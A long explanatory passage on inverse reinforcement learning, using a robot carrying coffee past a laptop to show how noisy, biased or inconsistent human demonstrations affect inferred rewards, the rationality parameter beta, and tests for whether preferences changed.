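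That doesn't show that the preference stayed the same. The 95 per cent range for the difference in log-odds runs from about −1.0 to 3.0, which is consistent with no change or a very large one. If the person's true rates were 80 per cent on Monday and 60 per cent on Tuesday, comparing sets of ten would detect the difference only about one time in six.

The standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions requires about 81 demonstrations per set to detect a difference between 80 and 60 per cent four times out of five, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Detecting a difference between 80 and 70 per cent requires about 293 per set. Few people would repeat a task such as carrying a cup across a table that many times, and each set in the button-pressing experiment had nine demonstrations.

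A choice between two routes provides little information. A full trajectory also records how far the cup stayed from the laptop at every moment, and if distance reflects what the person wants, fewer demonstrations may be enough. But the calculation assumes that the ten demonstrations are independent. If someone settles into a route and repeats it out of habit, their ten demonstrations contain as much information as perhaps five independent ones, and a test that counts them as ten will find changes of preference too easily.

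### When pooling hides a real change

Now suppose the person takes the detour 9 times out of 10 on Monday and once out of 10 on Tuesday. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of these choices. If one preference produced both sets, the best estimate of the detour rate is 50 per cent. If each set has its own preference, the best estimates are 90 and 10 per cent. The second explanation makes the observed choices about 1,600 times as probable as the first.

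Adding adjustable numbers to an explanation never worsens its best fit, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Its statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 14.7. With one extra adjustable number, a value above 3.84 rejects the single preference at the 5 per cent level. (For the 8 and 6 detours of the first example, the statistic is only 0.97.) Shuffling again leads to the same conclusion, since a random deal of ten detours and ten short paths would produce a split this uneven only about once in 900 tries.

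A machine that pools the two sets without testing them counts ten detours and ten short paths, and infers w = 1 + ln 1 = 1. That equals the penalty for the detour, so the person appears exactly indifferent between the routes, although they didn't behave that way on either day.

The pooled estimate also looks more trustworthy than it is. Its 95 per cent range runs from 0.12 to 1.88, which excludes the estimates from both separate sets, 3.20 and −1.20. Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions would narrow this range around a preference that the person never had. With 100 demonstrations from each day, it would run from 0.72 to 1.28.

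Pooling the two sets is right when the preference is the same in both. In the first example, it reduced the standard error of w to 0.49, from 0.79 for set A alone and 0.65 for set B alone. But standard methods pool by default. Merker and colleagues note that this treats every demonstration as if the person's attention followed the same pattern, which is false if someone asked the person to concentrate on the laptop before the second set.

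Rejecting a single preference doesn't show what changed, either. On Tuesday, the person was more likely to be in a hurry than to prefer the coffee near the laptop, which is the literal meaning of w = −1.20. If w stayed at 3.20 and the detour penalty c rose from 1 to 5.4, the model would predict the same one detour in ten, because behaviour in one room depends only on the difference w − c. Learners that fit several intentions to one person are designed for records like this.

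### How precisely can demonstrations fix the weights?

With several features, the standard error becomes a covariance matrix, which gives the uncertainty of each weight and the way errors in different weights go together. When the noisily rational model is correct and actions have certain outcomes, the matrix for n independent demonstrations is approximately

Cov(estimated θ) ≈ (1 / (nβ²)) × [Cov(φ(τ))]⁻¹

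Here Cov(φ(τ)) describes how the feature totals vary across the demonstrations the person might give, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. In the two-route example, the covariance is the single number p(1 − p), and the formula gives the standard errors used above.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a more general version that also covers people who do not fit the model. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a machine needs four times as many demonstrations to halve its typical error. They also prove that, under the conditions of the formula above, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor, so a better algorithm won't make two small sets yield the same preferences.

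Because of the inverse in the formula, weights are hard to estimate when the features barely vary. As with the kidney questions, close decisions are the most informative. Estimating w to the same precision takes about five times as many demonstrations from someone who takes the detour 95 per cent of the time as from someone who splits evenly between the routes. If a set contains ten detours and no short paths, the formula for w has no finite answer, and the learner has to use an upper limit or a prior assumption. A person who takes the detour 80 per cent of the time will produce such a set about one time in nine.

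Two sets can also yield different preferences when features are correlated. If a vase sits beside the laptop, any route that keeps clear of one also keeps fairly clear of the other. If the two closeness totals have a correlation of 0.9, estimating each weight to a given precision takes about five times as many demonstrations as it would if the totals were uncorrelated. At 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many. The sum of the two weights is still easy to estimate, so two sets can yield nearly the same sum while one puts nearly all the weight on the laptop and the other puts it on the vase. The two inferred rewards will predict nearly the same routes while the vase stays beside the laptop, but different ones once someone moves it.

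Villin and colleagues represent the remaining uncertainty as an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, which is wider in directions where the demonstrations carry less information. In the vase example, the wide direction is the one that shifts weight from the laptop to the vase. An environment can also give no information about some directions, and more demonstrations in that environment won't help with those. Villin and colleagues show that how badly a learned reward can do in a new environment depends on whether good behaviour there relies on the poorly known directions.

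The same mathematics can give a range for the reward of a particular option, which is often more useful than a range for each weight. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this for rewards learned from human feedback. In the new room, set A implies that the detour is better by 0.39, give or take 1.55, so a machine that reported this range would have good reason to ask before choosing.

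### A weak preference or an unsteady hand?

The example assumed that β = 1, but the demonstrations do not determine β. Set A determines only the product β(w − 1), which is 1.39. The set is therefore equally consistent with w = 2.39 and β = 1, w = 1.69 and β = 2, or w = 3.77 and β = 0.5.

Tuesday's set could therefore also come from a person who cared about the laptop as much as on Monday, with w still at 2.39, but was tired and chose less reliably. A β of 0.29 would then fit the six detours exactly. In the new room, a person whose w has fallen to 1.41 would want the short path, while a tired person whose w is still 2.39 would want the detour. A machine that keeps β fixed will always infer a weaker preference from the inconsistency.

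However, lower reliability can explain only some changes. As β falls towards zero, the share of detours moves towards one half but never crosses it. Carelessness could reduce detours from nine in ten to six in ten, but not to one in ten. For the majority choice to change, the person's preference or how burdensome the detour is must have changed.

The same confusion arises wherever researchers infer rewards from noisy choices. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study it in competitive games. They fix the overall size of the weights in advance and estimate β from the data. Their method still recovered the relative importance of the features when they deliberately assumed the wrong size, by a factor of up to ten in either direction. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalizing models, instead requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

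Fixing the scale is enough only if the demonstrations cover enough different trade-offs. In the coffee example the scale is already fixed, because c is known, but ten repetitions of one choice give only one equation for two unknowns, β and w. A second price supplies the missing equation. Suppose the person takes the detour 8 times in 10 when it costs 1, and 4 times in 10 when it costs 2. Then β(w − 1) = 1.39 and β(w − 2) = −0.41. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives β = 1.79, so w = 1.77. With only ten demonstrations at each price, the standard error of β is again 1.02, so a good estimate would also take many more demonstrations. Another option is to watch the person do a task whose reward is already known, because their mistakes show how reliably they choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this known reward a calibration reward.

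Economists face the same problem when they test whether people's preferences change during a long questionnaire. They can use a version of the likelihood-ratio test that lets reliability vary. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* applies it to three successive batches of questions answered by the same people. One model uses the same weights for all three batches but lets the noise level differ between them, so that tiredness towards the end does not count as a change of preference. The other model has separate weights for each batch. The result counts against stable preferences only if separate weights improve the fit beyond what varying noise can explain.

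A robot could run the same test on two demonstration sets. With four features, the model with separate weights has three more parameters than the model with shared weights and a separate β for each set, so the test statistic would have to exceed 7.8 to reject shared weights at the 5 per cent level. The economists' tests use answers from many people, and one person's demonstrations would rarely give such a test much power.

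Reliability does change in practice. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, the estimated scale factor, which plays the role of β, changed more than sixfold within each of two groups of patients over three months. Sometimes the weights seem to change while reliability stays the same. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* compared people's choices between livestock markets before and after a reminder to pay attention. The level of noise did not change significantly, and the change in the weights was significant only at the 10 per cent level. If that result is real, the reminder altered what people took into account more than how carefully they chose. Some learners allow for changes in what people take into account by giving each feature its own β.

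The scale factors in *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* and the weights in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* describe groups, so they don't show how far any one person shifts.

### How to compare two inferred rewards

Comparing two inferred rewards weight by weight can be misleading, because very different weights may lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every weight doesn't change which route is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds the same net bonus to every route. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights predict identical behaviour in an environment exactly when they differ only in directions that the environment gives no information about. Their error measure therefore ignores those directions and counts the others by how strongly they affect behaviour.

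Identical behaviour in one room is still not enough if the machine will work in another. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person chose it. For set A, this gives the detour −0.22 and the short path −1.61. With β = 1, those rewards reproduce the 8 detours in 10 exactly. But they do not depend on distance or the laptop, so a machine using them would keep taking the detour however long it became.

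Demonstrations from a second environment can expose such a reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which two environments determine the reward. Behaviour in one environment leaves one unknown number for every state, the value of being there. Two environments with |S| states each leave 2|S| unknowns, but the same reward has to explain the behaviour in both, so the unknowns must satisfy a set of linear equations. If the matrix of those equations has rank 2|S| − 1, the reward is fixed except for an added constant. The matrix depends only on how the two environments work and how heavily the person discounts the future, so a designer who knows these can check the condition before anyone gives a demonstration. The result assumes that the person wants the same thing in both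 environments.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. If something varies regardless of what the machine does, such as the weather, the reward could include a bonus for sunshine that no behaviour would reveal. Two inferred rewards could assign completely different values to sunshine without changing how the robot carries coffee.

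A direct way to compare two rewards is to have the machine plan with each in the rooms where it will work, then score each plan by the other reward. In the room where the detour carries a penalty of 2, sets A and B lead to opposite routes. The short path is worse by 0.39 under set A's reward, and the detour is worse by 0.59 under set B's. Both losses are small compared with the weights, because the two routes nearly tie under both rewards. The real loss could be greater, since set A's range for w extends to 3.94, and for a person with that w the short path would be worse by 1.94 on every trip.

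Testing plans in this way shows only what happens in the rooms tested. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The machine correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach it goes to C, the person's least favourite option. The paper proposes EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that needs no planning.

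EPIC has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the state before an action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Any bonus that depends only on where the machine is appears once in R and again, with the opposite sign, in the average, so it cancels. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of possible moves, and turns it into a distance:

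EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores the scale of the rewards and any added constant, so a distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent over those moves. A distance of 1 means they are exact opposites, and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

To estimate the distance roughly in the coffee example, suppose that there is no shaping to remove, and that closeness to the laptop and length of route vary independently and by equal amounts across the chosen moves. The correlation then depends only on the angle between the two lists of weights. Sets A and B are 0.11 apart, while the sets with nine detours and one detour are 0.88 apart. Two rewards separated by a small distance can still lead to different routes, as A and B do in the new room. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much reward a machine can lose by planning with one reward when the other is correct,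 provided that the chosen moves cover what the machine will do.

That condition is easy to violate. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward that was identical to the true one except for a distant false goal, which gave a higher reward than the real goal. When they calculated EPIC from an expert's routes, which never went near the false goal, the faulty reward's distance from the true one was below 0.001. Yet a machine trained on the faulty reward scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Adding random movements to the expert's routes raised the distance to about 0.40.

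Covering too many moves also causes problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where the rewards can be inaccurate. A sensible collection of moves for comparing two sets of coffee demonstrations would therefore cover the places where people might put the laptop, even if it never moved during the demonstrations, and leave out moves that the arm cannot make.

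## How do learners allow for random error in demonstrations?

Two sets of demonstrations can differ by chance alone, so a learner needs an estimate of how much random error they contain. In the noisily rational model, the parameter β sets that amount, and a lower β means more error.

Designers usually pick one value of β in advance, and according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian IRL methods still require them to specify it. Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for learning a task from a few demonstrations, uses 0.5 for how the person chooses a plan and 1.0 for how they carry it out. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and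 presses of an off switch.

### What goes wrong when β is too high or too low

In set A, 8 in 10 demonstrations take the detour, at a cost of 1. The machine infers w = 1 + 1.39/β from these, and both w and its standard error shrink as the assumed β grows.

| Assumed β | Inferred w | 95 per cent range for w | Machine's route when the detour costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.77 | 0.67 to 6.87 | Detour |
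| 1 | 2.39 | 0.84 to 3.94 | Detour |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.97 to 1.59 | Short path |

Suppose the person is erratic, with a true β of 0.5, and cares a lot about the laptop, with w at 3.77. A machine that assumes β = 5 treats the two short paths as nearly deliberate, so it infers a weak preference and takes the short path in the new room. Its range of likely values for w also falls far from 3.77, so it has no reason to ask the person.

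If the person is instead steady, with β = 5 and w = 1.28, and the machine assumes β = 0.5, it infers w = 3.77 and takes a detour that the person would not think worthwhile. But its range for w, from 0.67 to 6.87, still includes the true value. Underestimating β is therefore safer for a machine that takes its uncertainty into account, but much less so for one that acts on its best guess. With enough demonstrations, even the first machine would lose this protection, because the range would narrow around 3.77 and exclude the true value.

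Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give a mathematical argument for the same asymmetry. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by d, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βd). For a short path that is worse by 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 5, so a machine that assumes the higher β can nearly rule out the true reward after one slip. They also show that the machine becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.

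They also claim, too strongly, that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the machine assumes. Even with a perfect demonstrator, assuming too much error can distort the result. Suppose someone always takes the detour because w is slightly above its cost. At any ordinary value of β, a larger w makes ten detours out of ten more probable, so the true w is never the best fit.

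Later experiments support a low guess for β when demonstrations are scarce. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared four levels of demonstrator reliability in simulated grids, ranging from random movement to optimal behaviour. With little data, its method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they really were. The paper recommends a slight underestimate and leaves estimating β to future work.

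### Where the exponential curve comes from

The model's exponential curve is also an assumption about how people err. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Each amount by which the person's average reward falls short of the best possible corresponds to exactly one β. Anyone who does worse than choosing at random has a negative β, which means they favour the worse options.

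In the coffee task, suppose the detour is better by 1 and the person takes the short path 2 times in 10. Their average loss is 0.2, which corresponds to β = 1.39. If the detour were better by 2, the same average loss would mean taking the short path 1 time in 10, and β would be 1.10. If it were better by only 0.3, a person choosing at random would lose 0.15 on average, so an average loss of 0.2 would require a negative β.

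A person with a constant tolerance for loss therefore has a different β in each situation. The derivation supports the shape of the curve within one situation but does not justify using the same β in another.

### Estimating β from a known cost

A known cost gives the machine a unit for measuring reliability. In the earlier calculation, the person took the detour 8 times in 10 at a cost of 1 and 4 times in 10 at a cost of 2, which gave β = 1.79 and w = 1.77. On a graph of the log-odds of a detour against its cost, these are two points on a falling straight line. The line's steepness is β, and it crosses zero at a cost of w, where the person would be equally happy with either route.

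This can keep the machine from wrongly concluding that the person has changed. A machine that assumed β = 1 would infer w = 2.39 from the first set and 1.59 from the second, as if the person had come to care less about the laptop. With β = 1.79, one preference explains both sets. The method depends on the designer correctly measuring how much a detour bothers the person. If the second metre bothers someone more than the first but the designer counts them equally, the line becomes steeper and the person looks more reliable than they are.

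Ghosal and colleagues instead calibrate β on a task with a known reward, by finding the value that makes the person's choices most probable. If the detour scored one point more than the short path and the person took it 8 times in 10, β would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The machine then keeps this β fixed while it learns an unknown reward.

### How much does fitting β help?

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colours a simulated person crossed on the way to a goal. They fixed the overall size of the rewards. The simulated people gave three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and stops, in which they chose when to halt a robot. For each type, the researchers fitted β using four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces.

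When the simulated people were very erratic, learning with the fitted β was much better than learning with β = 1, and about as good as learning with the true value. When the true β was above 1, using the default of 1 hardly worsened the machine's behaviour, but it made the inferred weights less accurate. This matters when comparing the weights from two sets of demonstrations to find out whether a person has changed.

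Fitting β helped even with some errors that were not random. In one test, the simulated people were both short-sighted and too strongly drawn to the most intense moments of a trajectory. The test measured regret, scaled so that 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting β did not help for people who were too optimistic about what would happen. A lower β makes the machine rely less on biased choices but gives it no information about the direction of the bias.

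The researchers then recruited seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers ran the game at six steps a second and had the player's marker keep sliding whenever the player failed to press a key in time. For each reward, they fitted β to the same person's feedback on the other four rewards.

Fitting the level of random error improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the machine could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These results come from only seven people, and the reported averages treat the 35 trials as independent even though each person contributed five.

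The researchers could calibrate β because they had told people which reward to pursue. In ordinary use the machine doesn't know the person's reward, so Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β while averaging over the rewards the person might have. A calibrated value may also go out of date, since the counterpart of β was only moderately stable between sessions in the picture-choice game that Schaaf and colleagues studied. Someone who gives demonstrations on different days may need a new calibration each day.

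### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first, when the machine had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. But they treated all feedback as error-free. Ghosal and colleagues allowed for error and found that the best choice depends on how reliable the person is. With the same β for both types of feedback, demonstrations were more informative at high values and comparisons at low ones. In a small example they calculated exactly, the switch came at around β = 1, but this value depends on the size of the rewards and the available options.

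When a person is erratic, a comparison can reveal more than a demonstration, even though a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories and a comparison is a choice between two. Suppose there are 100 routes across the table, and only two would clearly distinguish someone who cares about the laptop from someone who doesn't. A careful demonstrator will probably pick one of those two, but an erratic one will usually produce one of the other 98, which reveals little about whether they care about the laptop. A comparison can offer just the two informative routes, so even an unreliable answer bears on that question.

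A wrong β can therefore lead the machine to request the wrong kind of feedback or misinterpret what it gets. Ghosal and colleagues separated these two problems by correcting β for only one step at a time. When comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β = 10 against 0.1) and the default β was 1, correcting it for the choice of question was particularly important. When the default was 10, which overestimated the reliability of every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable type, correcting β for the interpretation had a significant effect.

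### A low β as a warning that a feature is missing

Behaviour can also look random because the machine has no feature for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect this. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights and β, with the overall size of the weights fixed. If some set of weights explains the demonstrations well, the robot finds a high β for those weights. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, none of the available rewards explains the behaviour, and the robot can stop and ask.

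They tried this with 12 people who guided a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, with a laptop in between. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced the right weights with a high β. The best demonstration gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. A few poor demonstrations can make a whole collection look unreliable.

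The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot found low values of β for all the weights, which is the warning the method is meant to give. But from another starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

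The opposite failure occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a preference the robot did have a feature for. The highest-scoring movement was to drop straight to the tabletop and stay there, but people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. All 12 demonstrations together did reveal the right feature.

When β is low, the person may be careless, the machine's model may be missing a feature, or the machine may have pooled two sets of demonstrations that the person gave with different goals. Since β alone does not distinguish these causes, a low value is a good reason to ask a question, but not to discard the demonstrations.

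Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is the weight on effort. A push much harder than necessary gives a low β, which suggests the person is trying to change something the robot has no feature for. The robot then makes a smaller change to its weights.

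In a study with another 12 people, this reduced regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when it was present. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour, but did not feel that it understood them significantly better. This is expected, since ignoring a push does not teach the robot the missing feature.

### Reliability that changes during a demonstration

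A single β assumes that the person is equally reliable throughout. Someone guiding the arm may be steady over open table but clumsy near the laptop, where the arm is hard to move. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β depend on the state s, which here is the position of the arm:

P(τ) ∝ exp(sum over the trajectory of β(s) × θ·φ(s))

With this formula, one person's data is not enough to separate reliability from reward. The probabilities depend only on the product of the two at each point, and Lerner describes both with the same features, so swapping the two lists of weights leaves every probability unchanged. To separate them, Lerner assumes that several people share one reward but are unreliable in different places. Separate sets of demonstrations from one person could also work if the person was clumsy in different places each time, but not if they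 struggled with the same awkward reach in every set.

Because the formula multiplies the reward by β(s), a low β(s) makes the reward at that point count for little. If β is near zero beside the laptop, the penalty for being there almost vanishes, and the model oddly predicts that a clumsy person will go there more often. The model would avoid this if β(s) controlled how reliably the person picks their next movement but did not rescale the reward.

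There is little evidence for the proposal. Lerner planned to test it on recordings of people playing a cooperative cooking game but did not, and reports only that the method recovered the right weights from simulated behaviour in a small grid. A more recent paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), uses a related method that varies β from one answer to the next according to how reliable each answer is likely to be. It covers people's choices between pairs of language model outputs, but suggests that the method could extend to demonstrations.

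### What the person could have shown

Some apparent errors are the best the person can do with the controls they have. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach a robot to carry coffee upright. The joystick makes it hard to keep the cup level, and the person's best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have shown any trajectory, it finds many that spill less and infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

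The calculation goes wrong in Z, the sum over all the trajectories the person could have produced. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what a person can do learns the wrong reward with complete confidence, even if the person always picks the best trajectory available to them. If the robot instead underestimates what such a person can do, in the worst case it may learn nothing, because a choice reveals no preference when the robot's model includes only one option.

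Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long. Someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down has at most a 29 per cent chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, by adding small random movements, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command for longer. The robot then looks for a reward under which the person's trajectory is better than these similar or simpler ones.

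The researchers tested the new method with 10 people, who used a two-axis joystick to throw rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker and carry coffee. In each task, the researchers restricted or disturbed the controls so that nobody could show exactly what they wanted. The method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than either Bayesian IRL with no limits on the alternatives or a version that added only random movements.

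The test favoured the method, though, because the people in it always fell short of what they wanted. If someone carries the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop because they prefer that distance, a robot that takes 30 centimetres as the limit of their ability may infer that they would like the cup even farther away.

Two sets of demonstrations can also disagree because the person used different controls. Suppose the person guides the arm by hand on Monday, and on Tuesday uses a joystick that makes the detour almost impossible. Tuesday's short paths are then weak evidence of how much the person cares about the laptop, but a machine that uses the same Z for both days will infer that the person cares less. The framework of Jeon and colleagues can handle this because it multiplies the probabilities of separate observations and lets each have its own β and its own set of alternatives.

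### A bias and a precision for each set

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called IRLEED that estimates how demonstrators differ while it learns what they have in common. Every demonstrator i has a bias bᵢ, which shifts the reward weights, and a precision βᵢ. When actions have certain outcomes, the model is

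P(τ | demonstrator i) ∝ exp(βᵢ(θ + bᵢ)·φ(τ))

The shared weights θ represent the true reward. To learn them, the method uses the same comparison of averages as maximum-entropy IRL, but weights each demonstrator by their precision:

change in θ ∝ sum over i of βᵢ × (average φ in set i − average φ the model expects from i)

The learner adjusts each demonstrator's bias to fit that demonstrator's averages. It lowers a demonstrator's precision when the model predicts more reward than they earned, and raises it when the model predicts less.

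Beliaev and Pedarsani tested their method, IRLEED, in a small grid world, using five simulated demonstrators for each of 121 combinations of bias and precision. The behaviour it learned earned 30.3 per cent more reward on average than behaviour learned by maximum-entropy IRL. They also trained IRLEED on two Atari games, combining recordings of a simulated expert and skilled human players. It scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for a standard method. But the human recordings came from browser screenshots, with different colours and timing from the simulator. The improvement may therefore show that IRLEED copes with mismatched recordings, and is weak evidence about how it handles human inconsistency.

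In all these tests, the demonstrations came from separate sources. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not try the method on separate sets from one person, but the mathematics would allow it. Monday's set and Tuesday's set would each have their own bias and precision, with one shared reward.

More than one solution perfectly fits the sets with 8 and 6 detours out of 10. One gives both days β = 1 and a shared w of 1.90, with biases of +0.49 and −0.49. Another has no bias and makes the person 3.4 times as precise on Monday. These solutions can lead to different routes in the new room. When the detour costs 2, the machine would take the short path under the first solution. Under the second, if Monday's β is 1, w is 2.39 and the machine would take the detour.

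Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, and that the model could even set the shared reward to zero and explain everything through the biases. They penalise large biases to discourage this. In the coffee example, such a penalty would favour the explanation based on precision, whether or not it was correct. More features make the problem worse. With four features and two sets, the method must estimate 14 numbers from only eight feature averages.

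The sets with 9 detours and 1 detour show a different weakness. Precision cannot explain the reversal, because β is never negative, so the method has to use opposite biases for the two sets. The smallest such biases put the shared w at about 1, which is the same false indifference that pooling produced. A model with one true reward and two deviations cannot represent a person who wanted different things on the two days.

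Two studies from 2026 fix some of the unknowns in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard baseline that assumes one shared reward and sets each demonstrator's β from a stated level of skill. Merker and colleagues come closest to the case of one person giving two sets of demonstrations. They asked each person to attend to particular features in the second set, and they assume the same reward for both sets but a different β for each. They chose the high and low values of β by testing on simulated feedback. This works because they asked for the change between the sets and so know what it was.

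Fitting a separate bias to each set of demonstrations also cannot reveal an error that the person makes in every set. If someone misjudges the gap beside the laptop by the same amount on both days, the method can fit both sets equally well by adjusting the shared reward and leaving both biases at zero. The penalty on biases would favour that solution, and the machine would then treat the misjudgement as part of what the person wants.

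## What if the person's errors are systematic?

Someone who makes the same mistake in every demonstration keeps giving the machine more evidence for the wrong conclusion. Suppose the person with the coffee cup believes the detour takes longer than it does, and acts as if it lowers their reward by 1.5 when it really lowers it by 1. If they care about the laptop with w = 2.39 and have β = 1, they take the detour about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without the false belief. A machine given only the true figure of 1 for the detour infers w = 1.89.

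With ten demonstrations, the 95 per cent range for w would run from about 0.5 to 3.3, which includes the true value. With 100, the range would narrow to 1.46 to 2.32 and exclude it. In the new room, where the detour has a penalty of 2, the machine would confidently take the short path, although the person would want the detour if they knew how long it really took.

Villin and colleagues prove a general version of this for people whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. One part of their limit on the machine's loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other is proportional to how far the person falls short of their own best behaviour. "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias," they write. The machine also gets no warning that its model of the person is wrong, because a wrong model still yields a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and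 a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward is well defined but need not be the person's own.

### Same preferences, different choices

Systematic errors can also make a person inconsistent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two causes, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. For example, someone who wrongly believes a noodle shop is open might walk there, find it closed, and eat at a vegetarian cafe farther along the road. The next day they know the shop is closed and take another route, even though their taste in food hasn't changed.

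Evans and colleagues model inconsistency over time with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The number k sets how steeply the value falls. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. Thirty days earlier, the same payments count as $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one, but changes their mind when the day comes.

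In one of their scenarios, Alice and Beth are choosing where to eat. A donut chain has two identical branches, and the shortest way to the vegetarian cafe passes the farther one. For illustration, let donuts be worth 6 and a meal at the cafe 11, with the nearer branch 4 steps away, the farther branch 5, and the cafe 7.

From the start, the cafe counts as 11/8 = 1.38 and the nearer donuts as 6/5 = 1.20, so Alice sets off for the cafe. At the door of the second branch, the donuts count as 6 and the cafe, two steps farther on, as 11/3 = 3.67, so she goes in. Alice is a naive planner, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner, so she knows that the short route would end in donuts. She takes an 8-step route that avoids them, which makes the cafe count as 11/9 = 1.22 from the start.

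Alice's path is hard to explain with a noisily rational model, because if she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, type of planner and random error. From Alice's path, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

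They then compared the model with human judgement. In one test, a person ate donuts on two trips and went to the cafe on a third, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. With so few people, that is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it shows that many observers don't simply count choices.

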